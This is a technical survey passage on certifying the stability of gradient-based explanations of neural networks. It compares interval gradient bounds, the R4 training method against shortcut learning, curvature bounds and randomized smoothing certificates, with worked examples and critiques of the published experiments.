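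Each training step needs a new box for every example, so the bound has to be fast. Huang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* that semidefinite and mixed-integer solvers are also hard to run in parallel and to differentiate. Interval bounds avoid both problems.

An alternative is to search the region for the input whose gradient differs most from the gradient at $x$, and to penalise that difference. The search may miss the worst input, so it can underestimate the change, while the interval penalty overestimates it. Only the interval penalty directly reduces the quantity used for certification.

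The sum of widths weights all features equally, although a user may care only about the most important ones. In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen, Guo and colleagues argue that distances between explanations diverge from human perception and propose a metric for the stability of the top $k$ features.

### Why the penalty makes a network linear

If every width is zero, the gradient is the same at every input in the region, so the explained function is linear there. If this holds around two training inputs whose regions overlap, the function has the same gradient in both regions, because they share the inputs in the overlap. The function is therefore linear across any chain of overlapping regions where every width is zero.

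Wicker and colleagues illustrated this with the half-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents of points that no straight line can separate. As they increased $\epsilon_t$ or $\gamma_t$, the boundary between the classes became straighter, until the network was a linear classifier. They compared this with a penalty on the Hessian, which made the boundary smooth but not linear.

For a ReLU network, there are two ways to reduce the penalty. Take a version of the two-neuron network from the first section with an adjustable output weight $a$ and bias $b$,

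$$f(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2) + a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + b),$$

and the same region, within 0.2 of $(1, 0.9)$. With $a=3$ and $b=0$, the second neuron is unstable and both widths are 3, so the penalty is $6\alpha$. Lowering $a$ to zero removes the neuron's influence and leaves the gradient $(1,2)$. Raising $b$ to just above 0.3 keeps the neuron on throughout the region, and the gradient is then $(4,-1)$. The penalty is zero either way, but the two networks have different explanations.

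Gradient descent on the penalty tends to take the first route. While the neuron is unstable, its slope interval is $[0,1]$ whatever the value of $b$, so a small reduction in $a$ lowers the penalty but a small change in $b$ has no effect on it. The penalty also shrinks the neuron's incoming weights, which narrows its pre-activation range and may make the neuron stable if its bias is not zero. The classification loss can also move $b$, but that loss does not depend on the widths.

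Huang and colleagues have a term that would supply this missing signal. They train for certified predictions and want as many neurons as possible to have a constant output in the region. They cap each ReLU at a learned threshold $\vartheta$ and add the penalty

$$\max(0, u) + \max(0, \vartheta - l),$$

where $l$ and $u$ are the limits of the pre-activation. This depends on the limits themselves, so descent can move them. With these networks they could remove more than 45% of the rows and columns of the weight matrices when computing a local Lipschitz bound. For explanations, a neuron that is always on is as good as one that is always off, so a suitable version would push each range towards the nearer side of zero.

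The penalty can also flatten a network that is already linear, for example when the bounds are loose. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ has a constant derivative, but near zero the computed bounds on that derivative have width 2, and penalising this width shrinks the network's weights. Huang and colleagues describe the same effect for global Lipschitz bounds, where training against a loose bound over-regularises the network and lowers its accuracy.

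Weight intervals have a similar effect. As the section on interval bounds showed, they give each entry of a score's gradient a width of at least $2\gamma_t$ times that entry's absolute value, so only a zero gradient avoids the penalty. Wicker and colleagues describe the weight term as another way to enforce linear behaviour, but it also penalises the size of the gradient.

The range of the gradient also depends on whether the explained function is a score or the loss. Suppose a two-class linear classifier has the score $4x$, and consider inputs between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. The derivative of the score is always 4. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss for the positive class runs from about $-2.39$ to $-1.61$, a width of 0.79, because the predicted probability changes with $x$. Training can remove that width only by making the score flatter.

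### Financial data and handwritten digits

On the Adult and German Credit datasets, Wicker and colleagues trained fully connected networks with two layers of 256 neurons for 100 epochs, using $\alpha = 1$. The simulated attacker tried to push gender into the five most important features. They compared their loss with standard training, with a Hessian penalty on a softplus network, and with "L2" training, which their appendix defines as a penalty on the squared length of the gradient at a noisy copy of the input. (The main text instead describes it as a penalty on gradient differences.)

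The attack succeeded against the standard and L2 networks on Adult, but all the networks were harder to attack on German Credit. On both datasets, the networks trained with the gradient certification loss were the most robust to attack and the only ones certified, with no drop in accuracy. The method may suit tabular data because a nearly linear model is often adequate for such data.

On MNIST, this training reduced test accuracy by a consistent 2% for every 0.01 added to $\epsilon_t$. The experiments used a fully connected network and a small convolutional network with two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 100 neurons. Both were trained for 35 epochs with $\alpha = 0.5$. The paper gives three different descriptions of the fully connected network: two layers of 128 neurons in the main text, two hidden layers of 256 in the list of hyperparameters, and a single hidden layer of 128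 in the extended comparison. Anyone replicating the experiments would have to check the published code to find out which is correct.

The most striking MNIST result is a certificate at radius 1.0 for the fully connected network. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so a box of this radius around any image contains every possible image. Wicker and colleagues conclude that no input can move the explanation into a corner of the picture.

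The certificate rules out only the 20 corner masks, so the explanation could still differ between images, for example by moving from the top half of the digit to the bottom half.

The network cannot be completely flat if the code applied the stated threshold, because an explanation of all zeros would count as a successful attack. The box of gradient bounds must therefore exclude the zero vector, so at least one pixel's derivative keeps the same sign over the whole input space. This is a strong property for a neural network and suggests that training had made this one close to linear.

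The extended comparison tests the methods at smaller radii, 0.0125 for MNIST and 0.02 for PneumoniaMNIST. At these radii, some explanations could also be certified for networks trained with L2, which does not use the box, although many fewer than for networks trained with the gradient certification loss. L2 training probably helps by shrinking the weights, which narrows the interval bounds.

More of the MNIST networks' predictions could also be certified, although the loss has no term for this. Interval bounds on the scores are tighter when the weights are small and few neurons are unstable, so the same changes help certify both predictions and gradients.

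### Medical images

The medical experiments used the same convolutional network on 28-by-28-pixel images. Wicker and colleagues trained with input and weight intervals of 0.01 and tested with 0.025, against the same 20 corner masks. Only their loss gave non-trivial certificates at these settings.

The reported drops in accuracy are 3% on PneumoniaMNIST and 5% on DermaMNIST, a set of colour photographs of skin conditions. According to a caption in the appendix, however, accuracy on DermaMNIST fell by 20% while certified input robustness rose from 0% to 73%. In the accompanying text, the 20% drop is reported for BloodMNIST, a set of blood-cell images, and described as the largest for any dataset tested. The caption most likely names the wrong dataset, in which case the 73% is also for BloodMNIST. Wicker and colleagues expect that better tuning could reduce the 20% drop significantly.

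The average gradient width of 10.199 in the first section is for a PneumoniaMNIST network with standard training. Certified prediction training, which uses interval bounds on the scores, lowered the width to 0.026, a factor of about 390. The paper gives no width for the gradient certification loss, but the remaining gap of two orders of magnitude from certified prediction training would put it near 0.0003.

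The three figures may exaggerate the differences in stability because widths shrink along with the gradient. Strong prediction training did not make the half-moons classifier linear, and Wicker and colleagues mark a region where its gradient could mislead a user.

### Bounding only the irrelevant features

Ghitu and colleagues instead use gradient bounds to discourage *shortcut learning*, in which a network relies on irrelevant features that happened to correlate with the label in the training data. For example, a network that diagnoses pneumonia may rely on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray. Training can discourage this if someone has marked the irrelevant pixels with a mask $m$, which is 1 for each irrelevant feature and 0 for each relevant one.

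An earlier method, *right for the right reasons* (R³), penalises the gradient entries of the masked features at each training input. But these entries can be small at the training input and large nearby. *Robustly right for the right reasons* (R⁴), the method of Ghitu and colleagues, therefore penalises the largest value that they reach in a region:

$$\ell\big(f^{\theta}(x), y\big) + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\| \le \epsilon} \big\| m \odot \nabla_x f^{\theta}(x + m \odot \xi) \big\|_2 .$$

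Only the masked features vary, and only their derivatives are constrained. The region they vary over can be fairly large, because the network should ignore any change to these features and the derivatives of the relevant features are unconstrained.

The exact maximum is intractable for complex networks, so three methods approximate it. Rand-R⁴ tries random perturbations and keeps the worst, while Adv-R⁴ searches with gradient steps. Both underestimate the maximum. Cert-R⁴ overestimates it by computing an interval gradient box and taking the corner farthest from the gradient at $x$.

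As printed, all three penalties measure how far the gradient moves from its value at $x$, whereas the objective penalises the gradient's size. A linear shortcut such as $100x_1$ has a large but constant derivative, so these penalties would not penalise it. The gradient box gives a valid limit on the size just as easily, by taking the endpoint of each range with the larger absolute value. The code probably does penalise size, because the appendix describes the text version of Rand-R⁴ as using the gradients themselves, and the trained networks did learn to ignore simple shortcuts.

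The table gives *worst-group accuracy* in percent, which is the accuracy on the group of test examples that the network classifies least accurately. In Decoy MNIST, every image has a small patch in one corner whose shade indicates the digit in training but is unrelated to it in testing. Decoy DERM uses coloured patches on skin images in the same way. ISIC contains real skin images, and about half of the benign cases have colourful patches. In the plant dataset, the backgrounds reveal the class. IBP-Ex + R³, the best earlier method, adds R³ to interval bounds on the network's output.

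| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | ISIC | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.4 | 48.4 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| R³ | 85.4 | 68.3 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| IBP-Ex + R³ | 88.1 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Rand-R⁴ (sampled) | 88.9 | 69.5 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| Adv-R⁴ (adversarial) | 89.5 | 70.5 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
| Cert-R⁴ (certified) | 94.7 | 78.1 | 71.5 | 82.3 |

The certified version does clearly better than the sampled version on the two decoy datasets. On ISIC the sampled version has the higher average, but the results vary too much between runs to tell which is better. Certified training raised accuracy in these experiments, unlike in those of Wicker and colleagues. The penalty here removes a dependence that hurts the network at test time, while a penalty on every feature also restricts the useful ones.

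Ghitu and colleagues also computed interval widths for the masked features, averaged over those features:

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | ISIC | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 497 | 6,742 | 0.423 | 4,011 |
| R³ | 4.35 | 5,763 | 0.0017 | 4,520 |
| IBP-Ex + R³ | 3.43 | 2,892 | 2.88 | 1,105 |
| Rand-R⁴ (sampled) | 2.10 | 3,790 | 1.39 | 1,286 |
| Adv-R⁴ (adversarial) | 2.02 | 3,505 | 0.400 | 1,788 |
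| Cert-R⁴ (certified) | 0.93 | 1.30 | 0.901 | 89.4 |

On Decoy DERM, certified training reduced the width from 6,742 to 1.3. Part of this must come from tighter bounds, since training against a bound favors weights for which the bound is tight. The sampled and adversarial versions still had widths above 3,500, and it is unclear whether their gradients vary that much or the intervals are loose.

The Decoy DERM result is also notable for the size of the network. Its four convolutional and three fully connected layers, listed in the appendix, have about 16 million weights, far more than the half a million parameters that Wicker and colleagues mention. The plant network is larger still, with about 177 million weights in one layer. Certified training lowered its average width by a factor of 45, to 89, which is still unlikely to certify much. A masked certificate is easier to obtain than a full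 one because most of the input stays fixed.

On ISIC, the certified version has a width of 0.901, compared with 0.423 for standard training. R³ has by far the smallest width, but its average accuracy is 72.5%, against 82.0% for standard training. Its width for the relevant features is also close to zero, at 0.002. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that R³ made the network insensitive to both kinds of feature, so it learned poorly from either.

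No certified results appear for the two datasets with large pre-trained networks, which are Decoy IMDB with BERT and Salient ImageNet with ResNet-18. On Decoy IMDB, a set of film reviews with misleading words, the adversarial version had the best worst-group accuracy, 83.0%. Certified training depends on the architecture even on the decoy datasets. When Ghitu and colleagues added or removed layers, worst-group accuracy dropped rapidly while the widths stayed close to zero. They suspect a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and small widths, and suggest loosening the guarantee during training.

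Cert-R⁴ needed few annotations, however. On Decoy MNIST, its worst-group accuracy hardly changed as masks were removed, until none were left. The accuracy of the masks mattered more than their number, and masks that were too large did the most harm because they also suppressed relevant features.

Methods without certificates already train much larger models. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) compares several on ResNet50 and ViT-B/16, an image transformer, using 224 by 224 pixel images. Its implicit form of curvature regularisation matches the robustness of the explicit form with about a quarter of the training compute. The paper measures how sensitive the explanations are without bounding that sensitivity, so a stronger attack could still succeed.

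### Stability and faithfulness

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes how the model uses its features. Stability alone does not guarantee this. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues show in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that the explanation with the lowest sensitivity is a constant, which gives no information about the model. Training can achieve stability in a similarly uninformative way, because a network that ignores its input has a gradient of zero everywhere and a box of zero width. The R³ network on ISIC had moved in this direction.

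However, a narrow gradient box does guarantee one kind of faithfulness. According to *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a gradient explanation is completely faithful only when the model has no curvature, and the penalty pushes the network towards that case. The widths even limit the error. Along the straight line from $x$ to another input $x'$ in the region, no derivative differs from its value at $x$ by more than its width, so

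$$\big| f(x') - f(x) - \nabla f(x)^\top (x' - x) \big| \;\le\; \sum_i \delta_i\,|x'_i - x_i| \;\le\; \epsilon \sum_i \delta_i .$$

The last sum is the training penalty if the explained function is the score and only the input varies. In the original two-neuron network, the widths are 3 and the radius is 0.2, so the gradient predicts any score in the region to within 1.2. At $(0.8, 1.1)$, the gradient from the centre predicts a score of 2.1, but the true score is 3.0, an error of 0.9. With widths of 0.01 instead of 3, the error would be at most 0.004.

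A user who deploys the trained network therefore gets a gradient that describes it well near $x$. The remaining objection is that this network may be simpler and less accurate than the one standard training would have produced, and its gradient does not explain that other network. If certified training on BloodMNIST reduces accuracy by 20%, a hospital may well prefer the more accurate network, to which the certificate does not apply.

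Smoothing an explanation after training instead preserves the network's accuracy, but the smoothed explanation describes a different function. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) calls this function a surrogate and measures its gap from the original. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that an explanation can become less faithful as it becomes more robust, with SmoothGrad as their example. They also prove that a robust model has robust explanations without this loss of faithfulness. Making the model robust, however, reduces its accuracy.

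Some evidence suggests that training for robustness makes explanations more faithful in practice. Yeh and colleagues report that adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, made gradient explanations less sensitive and more faithful. Wicker and colleagues make two observations about their loss, one about bias and one about sparsity.

For the bias test, they corrupted the labels in the financial datasets. They gave a random proportion $p$ of the majority group a positive label and the same proportion of the minority group a negative one, so that the network would learn to use the sensitive feature. They measured that feature's share of the total absolute gradient. The share was much higher after gradient certification training than after the other methods, which made the planted bias easier to see in the explanation. They attribute this to local linearity and warn that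 this approach should not replace a full fairness evaluation.

This is evidence that the penalty does not simply hide what the network does. It is weaker evidence for faithfulness, because each method trains a different network. A linear model can easily learn a planted correlation with one feature, so a nearly linear network may rely more heavily on the sensitive feature. The higher share would then be correct, but certified training would have increased the bias it reflects.

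Explanations from the trained networks are also sparser and seem to match the intuitively important parts of the image. Wicker and colleagues show the first test image of each medical dataset to avoid choosing favourable examples. But an explanation that looks sensible to a person can still be wrong about the network. The sparsity may also come directly from the training method, because the weight intervals penalise the sum of absolute gradient entries, which is a standard way to push entries to zero.

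The worst-group accuracies reported by Ghitu and colleagues are more direct evidence, because they test the network's behaviour. On Decoy MNIST, the certified network's small derivatives for the patch imply that it ignores the patch, and its worst-group accuracy was still 94.7% when the patch's shade no longer matched the digit. On Decoy DERM, the network had not become flat everywhere, since the average width was 1.3 for the masked features and 454 for the relevant ones.

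The bias test allows a similar check. Wicker and colleagues already measure how much the predicted probabilities change between people who differ only in their sensitive features, and they use this measure to confirm that the corrupted labels made the classifiers more biased. Comparing this change with the gradient share for each training method would show whether the certified network's explanation is more accurate or its predictions are more biased.

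## Certificates from curvature bounds and randomized smoothing

A gradient box bounds the slope of every neuron and combines the results. Two other methods limit how quickly the explanation can change with the input. A *curvature bound* applies to the network's own gradient and requires the network to be smooth. *Randomized smoothing* replaces the explanation with its average over random noise added to the input. This average changes slowly even where the original explanation jumps.

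### Curvature of a smooth network

As the first section noted, a limit on the Hessian also limits how much the gradient can change. If the norm of the Hessian is at most $K$ throughout a box or a ball, any two inputs in it satisfy

$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le K\,\|x' - x\| .$$

For one hidden layer of softplus neurons, $K$ takes only a few steps to derive. Differentiating the score twice gives

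$$f(x) = \sum_r w_r\,\mathrm{softplus}(v_r^\top x + b_r), \qquad \nabla^2 f(x) = \sum_r w_r\, h_r(x)\, v_r v_r^\top,$$

where $h_r$ is the second derivative of softplus at neuron $r$. It lies between 0 and $\beta/4$, and nothing else in the Hessian depends on the input. Setting $h_r = \beta/4$ for neurons with positive output weights and $h_r = 0$ for the others gives an upper limit on the largest eigenvalue. The opposite choice gives a lower limit on the smallest one. Together they yield

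$$K = \frac{\beta}{4}\,\max\left\{\lambda_{\max}\Big(\sum_{w_r>0} w_r v_r v_r^\top\Big),\; \lambda_{\max}\Big(\sum_{w_r<0} |w_r| v_r v_r^\top\Big)\right\},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, prove this bound for any activation function whose second derivative is bounded. They use it to certify predictions, but the same $K$ limits the change in a gradient explanation.

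The two-neuron network from the first section has positive output weights, and the sum of the matrices is $\begin{pmatrix}4 & -1\\ -1 & 7\end{pmatrix}$. The largest eigenvalue of this sum is about 7.30, so replacing ReLU with softplus gives $K \approx 1.83\beta$. In the usual region, each coordinate is within 0.2 of its value at the centre, $(1, 0.9)$. The corners are 0.283 from the centre, so the gradient differs from its central value by at most $0.52\beta$. The table compares this bound with the distance from the central gradient to the farthest corner of an interval gradient box.

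| $\beta$ | Curvature limit | Gradient-box limit | Largest true change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 5.16 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| 100 | 51.6 | 4.24 | 4.24 |

The two methods agree closely for the smoothest network. As $\beta$ grows, the curvature limit grows in proportion, while the box stops growing because the slope of softplus never exceeds 1. But a small $\beta$ changes the network. With $\beta = 1$, the score at the centre is 5.09 instead of 3.1.

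Lowering $\beta$ also helps only if the weights do not compensate for the change. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski and colleagues show that rescaling the first and last weight matrices and the biases turns a softplus network with one $\beta$ into a network with a different $\beta$ that computes the same function. In their experiments, the weight norms stayed roughly constant when they trained with a smaller $\beta$, so the networks did become smoother.

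Like gradient boxes, curvature bounds can miss cancellation. For example, the function $\mathrm{softplus}(x) - \mathrm{softplus}(-x)$ equals $x$, so it has no curvature, but the formula gives $K = \beta/4$.

### Why ReLU has no finite bound

In the original two-neuron network with ReLU, the gradient jumps from $(4,-1)$ to $(1,2)$ across the line $x_1 = x_2$, a change of length 4.24. Two inputs on opposite sides of the line can be any distance $d > 0$ apart, and $K$ would have to be at least $4.24/d$ for each such $d$. This bound grows without limit as $d$ shrinks, so no finite $K$ is large enough.

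Dombrowski and colleagues derive a different bound for ReLU networks. Let $M$ be the product of the Frobenius norms of the weight matrices, where the *Frobenius norm* is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They prove that if a path from one input to another crosses $k$ kinks, the squared change in the gradient is at most $kM^2$.

The printed proof bounds each jump by $M$ and then adds the squares, which is not valid for jumps in the same direction. For example, the gradient of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ jumps by 1 twice. The square of the total change is 4, but the squares of the jumps sum to 2.

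The theorem still holds because $M$ alone always bounds the change in the gradient. The gradient is a sum over all routes from the input to the output. Each route contributes the product of its weights if all its neurons are active, and zero otherwise. Between two inputs, a route's contribution can appear, disappear or stay the same, so the total change cannot exceed the sum of the absolute products, whose norm is at most $M$. In the example, $M$ is exactly 2.

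For the two-neuron network, $M$ is 8.37, about twice the true change. $M$ is also the same for every region that contains a kink, however small the region or the jump, whereas a gradient box narrows as neurons become stable.

### Curvature in deeper networks

For smooth networks with several layers, Dombrowski and colleagues bound the Hessian by a sum of products of Frobenius norms, with one term per layer. Singla and Feizi use a tighter formula,

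$$K = h\sum_{I} \big(r^{(I)}\big)^2 \max_j S^{(I)}_j ,$$

where the sum runs over the hidden layers and $h$ is the largest absolute second derivative of the activation function. The number $r^{(I)}$ bounds how fast the pre-activations of layer $I$ can change with the input, and $S^{(I)}_j$ bounds the influence of neuron $j$ in that layer on the score. On the two-neuron network, this formula gives $3.98\beta$ and the Frobenius formula gives $5.53\beta$, compared with $1.83\beta$ from the calculation for one hidden layer.

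Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, instead propagate a curvature bound from layer to layer. The chain rule shows how such a bound builds up. If a function $p$ with Lipschitz constant $L_p$ and curvature bound $K_p$ feeds into a function $q$ with constants $L_q$ and $K_q$, the composition has a curvature of at most

$$K_q L_p^2 + L_q K_p .$$

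The squared term makes curvature bounds loosen faster with depth than Lipschitz bounds do. For ten layers, each with a Lipschitz constant of 2 and a curvature bound of 1, the network's Lipschitz bound is 1,024 and its curvature bound is 523,776.

Singla and Feizi saw this effect in prediction certificates for sigmoid networks trained on handwritten digits, with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer. They compared their certificates with those from CROWN, a method that uses linear bounds. On the normally trained four-layer network, the average certified radius was 0.005 from curvature and 0.195 from CROWN. When they added $K$ to the training loss as a penalty, the averages rose to 1.05 from curvature and 0.41 from CROWN, and test accuracy fell by only one percentage point. Like interval bounds, curvature bounds are therefore most useful on networks trained to keep those bounds small.

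These bounds hold at every input, so once $K$ is known for a network, certifying the explanation of a new input takes a single multiplication. But a global bound is no tighter in regions where the network is nearly linear. Singla and Feizi improved their certificates for normally trained two-layer networks by bounding the second derivatives locally. A simple extension of this method to deeper networks brought no significant improvement.

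No published experiment in this line of work certifies explanations through curvature. Dombrowski and colleagues tested their training methods by adding random noise to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and measuring the correlation between the gradient explanations before and after. Combining weight decay, softplus with $\beta = 10$ and a penalty on the Hessian raised the average correlation from 0.32 to 0.73. Random noise is much weaker than an attack, so these correlations don't bound how much an explanation could change in the worst case.

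### Averaging the explanation over noise

Averaging the gradient over noisy inputs gives the gradient of the averaged score, and averaging smooths out the score's kinks. Singla and Feizi prove that randomized smoothing bounds a network's curvature. If the gradient norm of a ReLU network never exceeds $L$ and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the averaged score has curvature at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,L/\sigma$, or about $0.8L/\sigma$. The bound requires a global Lipschitz constant, and the known bounds on that constant are very loose for large networks.

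*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) introduced smoothing certificates for explanations. It avoids the constant by rescaling the explanation so that every entry lies between 0 and 1. Let $\bar h_i(x)$ be the average of entry $i$ when Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to the input $x$, and let $\Phi$ be the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Moving the input by a distance $\rho$ changes $\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_i)$ by at most $\rho/\sigma$.

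Among explanations with the same average, the worst case is one that equals 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, because its average can fall fastest. If that average is 0.84, the input is one standard deviation inside the boundary, and moving straight towards the boundary by $\rho$ lowers the average to $\Phi(1 - \rho/\sigma)$.

Now take two features with $\bar h_i > \bar h_j$. The higher one can fall by $\rho/\sigma$ on this scale while the lower one rises by the same amount, so their order cannot change within the radius

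$$\rho = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar h_i) - \Phi^{-1}(\bar h_j)\right).$$

In the two-neuron ReLU network, suppose the explanation gives 1 to the feature with the larger absolute gradient and 0 to the other. With noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ around $(1, 0.9)$, the unstable neuron is on for 76% of the noisy inputs, so the average scores are 0.76 and 0.24. The certified radius is 0.071, which is exactly the distance to the line where the original ranking changes.

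Levine and colleagues mention a certificate by Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola that finds this distance directly by computing how far a ReLU network stays linear around an input. The two agree here because the network has a single flat boundary nearby.

The averaged gradient is $(3.28, -0.28)$, which isn't the network's gradient at any input. A smoothing certificate covers only the averaged explanation, so the original gradient at a perturbed input may still be completely different.

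### The top-k certificate

Levine and colleagues certify how many of the $K$ most important features stay in the top $K$ (here $K$ is a number of features, not a curvature bound). At least $i$ of them stay if the $i$-th largest average provably remains above the $(2K-i)$-th largest. This condition, as printed, is one rank stricter than necessary. If fewer than $i$ stayed, at least $K-i+1$ features from outside the top $K$ would enter it, and at least one of those would come from rank $2K-i+1$ or lower. For $i = K$, the printed condition compares a feature with itself, so it can never certify that all $K$ stay. Using rank $2K-i+1$ would fix this.

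A program can only estimate the averages from a finite number $q$ of noisy copies. With probability at least $p$, every one of the $n$ estimates is within

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2n/(1-p)\big)}{2q}}$$

of the true average, and the certificate has to allow for this error in both features. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 input values and $p = 0.95$, the usual 50 copies give $c = 0.395$. Two features would have to differ by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 8,192 copies $c$ falls to 0.031.

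Even then, the certificates for an ordinary averaged gradient were useless. Levine and colleagues therefore proposed *Sparsified SmoothGrad*, which sets the largest entries, a fixed fraction of the total, to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging. The average then measures how often a feature is among the most important ones. It gave non-trivial certificates on ImageNet for $\rho = 0.03$ when the set to preserve was the top 20% of features.

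This radius is very small. It limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation when pixel values range from 0 to 1. In an ordinary image file with 256 levels per value, an attacker staying within this radius could change about 58 of the 150,528 values by one level each.

### Pixel-level certificates

Anani and colleagues certify each pixel separately. Their method makes the same reduction to ones and zeros, then records how often each pixel gets each label under noise. If one label provably has a probability above a threshold $\tau$, the smoothed map keeps that label at every input within

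$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

Otherwise the method abstains. The default settings are $\sigma = 0.15$, $\tau = 0.75$ and 100 noisy copies, which give a radius of 0.10 at a confidence of 99.9%.

The experiments tested 12 explanation methods on 100 ImageNet images and five classifiers: ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152, VGG-11 and the image transformer ViT-B/16. For explanations at the level of input pixels, RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the score changes, had the most certified pixels. LRP, which passes the score back through the network by special rules instead of derivatives, came second. The plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients had almost no certified pixels.

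However, the few pixels certified for the plain gradient were in the right place. Anani and colleagues arranged pictures of four different classes in a grid and asked for an explanation of one class. At radius 0.10, the gradient had the largest share of its certified important pixels in the picture of that class.

A high certification rate can also be misleading. When the gradient was computed with respect to the last spatial layer of the convolutional networks instead of the pixels, almost every pixel was certified, but the maps were nearly constant grids that located the correct picture no better than chance.

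The near-zero result for the plain gradient does not show that it is unstable within the certified radius of 0.10. A pixel passes only if its label is consistent under noise with $\sigma = 0.15$ on 150,528 values. This noise has a typical length of 58, almost 600 times the radius.

Some failures occur only because there are too few samples. At $\tau = 0.95$, the certified fraction was zero for every explanation method, and Anani and colleagues say that this threshold needs more samples. A pixel whose label has a probability of exactly 0.95 gets the same label in all 100 copies with a probability of 0.6%, which exceeds the permitted error of 0.1%. Even a pixel whose label never changes therefore cannot pass with 100 copies; it needs at least 135.

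### How the guarantees compare

| | Gradient box | Curvature bound | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation covered | the network's own gradient | the network's own gradient, if the network is smooth | an average over noise, usually of ones and zeros |
| Guarantee | certain | certain | holds with a chosen probability, such as 95% or 99.9% |
| Perturbation | a limit for each feature | a limit on total Euclidean length | a limit on total Euclidean length |
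| Networks tested | convolutional, over 500,000 parameters | up to 4 layers with 1,024 neurons each (Singla and Feizi) | ResNet-152 and ViT-B/16 (Anani and colleagues) |
| Work per image | about four forward passes with intervals | one multiplication once $K$ is known | 100 to 8,192 explanations |

The probability in a smoothing certificate comes from the random sampling. If the estimates are accurate, the guarantee covers every perturbation within the radius, including any chosen by an attacker. The certificate of Levine and colleagues compares the estimated map at the original input with the exact average at the perturbed input, so a user who estimates both maps has to allow for sampling error twice.

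Limiting the change to each pixel also differs greatly from limiting the total length of the perturbation. If each of 784 pixels can change by 0.01, a certificate for total length has to cover a radius of 0.28 to include every allowed perturbation. For an ImageNet picture, a radius of 0.10 allows each value to change by only 0.00026 if all values change equally. Anani and colleagues cite later work by Liu and colleagues that tightens the top-$k$ certificate and extends it to other norms.

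Smoothing scales to large networks because it treats the network as a black box and needs no bounds on its neurons, whereas interval bounds certify nothing on a network as large as VGG-16. Smoothing still requires a lot of computation, though. With RISE, which uses 6,000 random masks per explanation, certifying one image with 100 noisy copies takes 600,000 forward passes.

### Verified explanations of the prediction

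Some recent methods produce "verified explanations" that guarantee nothing about the gradient. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, look for a set of features that, when held fixed, prevents any change of up to $\epsilon$ in the others from altering the predicted class. Their algorithm runs a verifier on the features in turn. It distinguishes features that can change the prediction from those on which the verifier timed out, and it found some of the first kind in a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLU neurons.

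In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) start from one dangerous mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h sign. They rank the features by their influence on that mistake and prove that changing a set of the most influential features by up to $\epsilon$ cannot cause the mistake.

These claims are very different from gradient stability. In the first section's example of a certified prediction with an unstable explanation, no change within the region can alter the prediction, so the set of features needed to guarantee it is empty.
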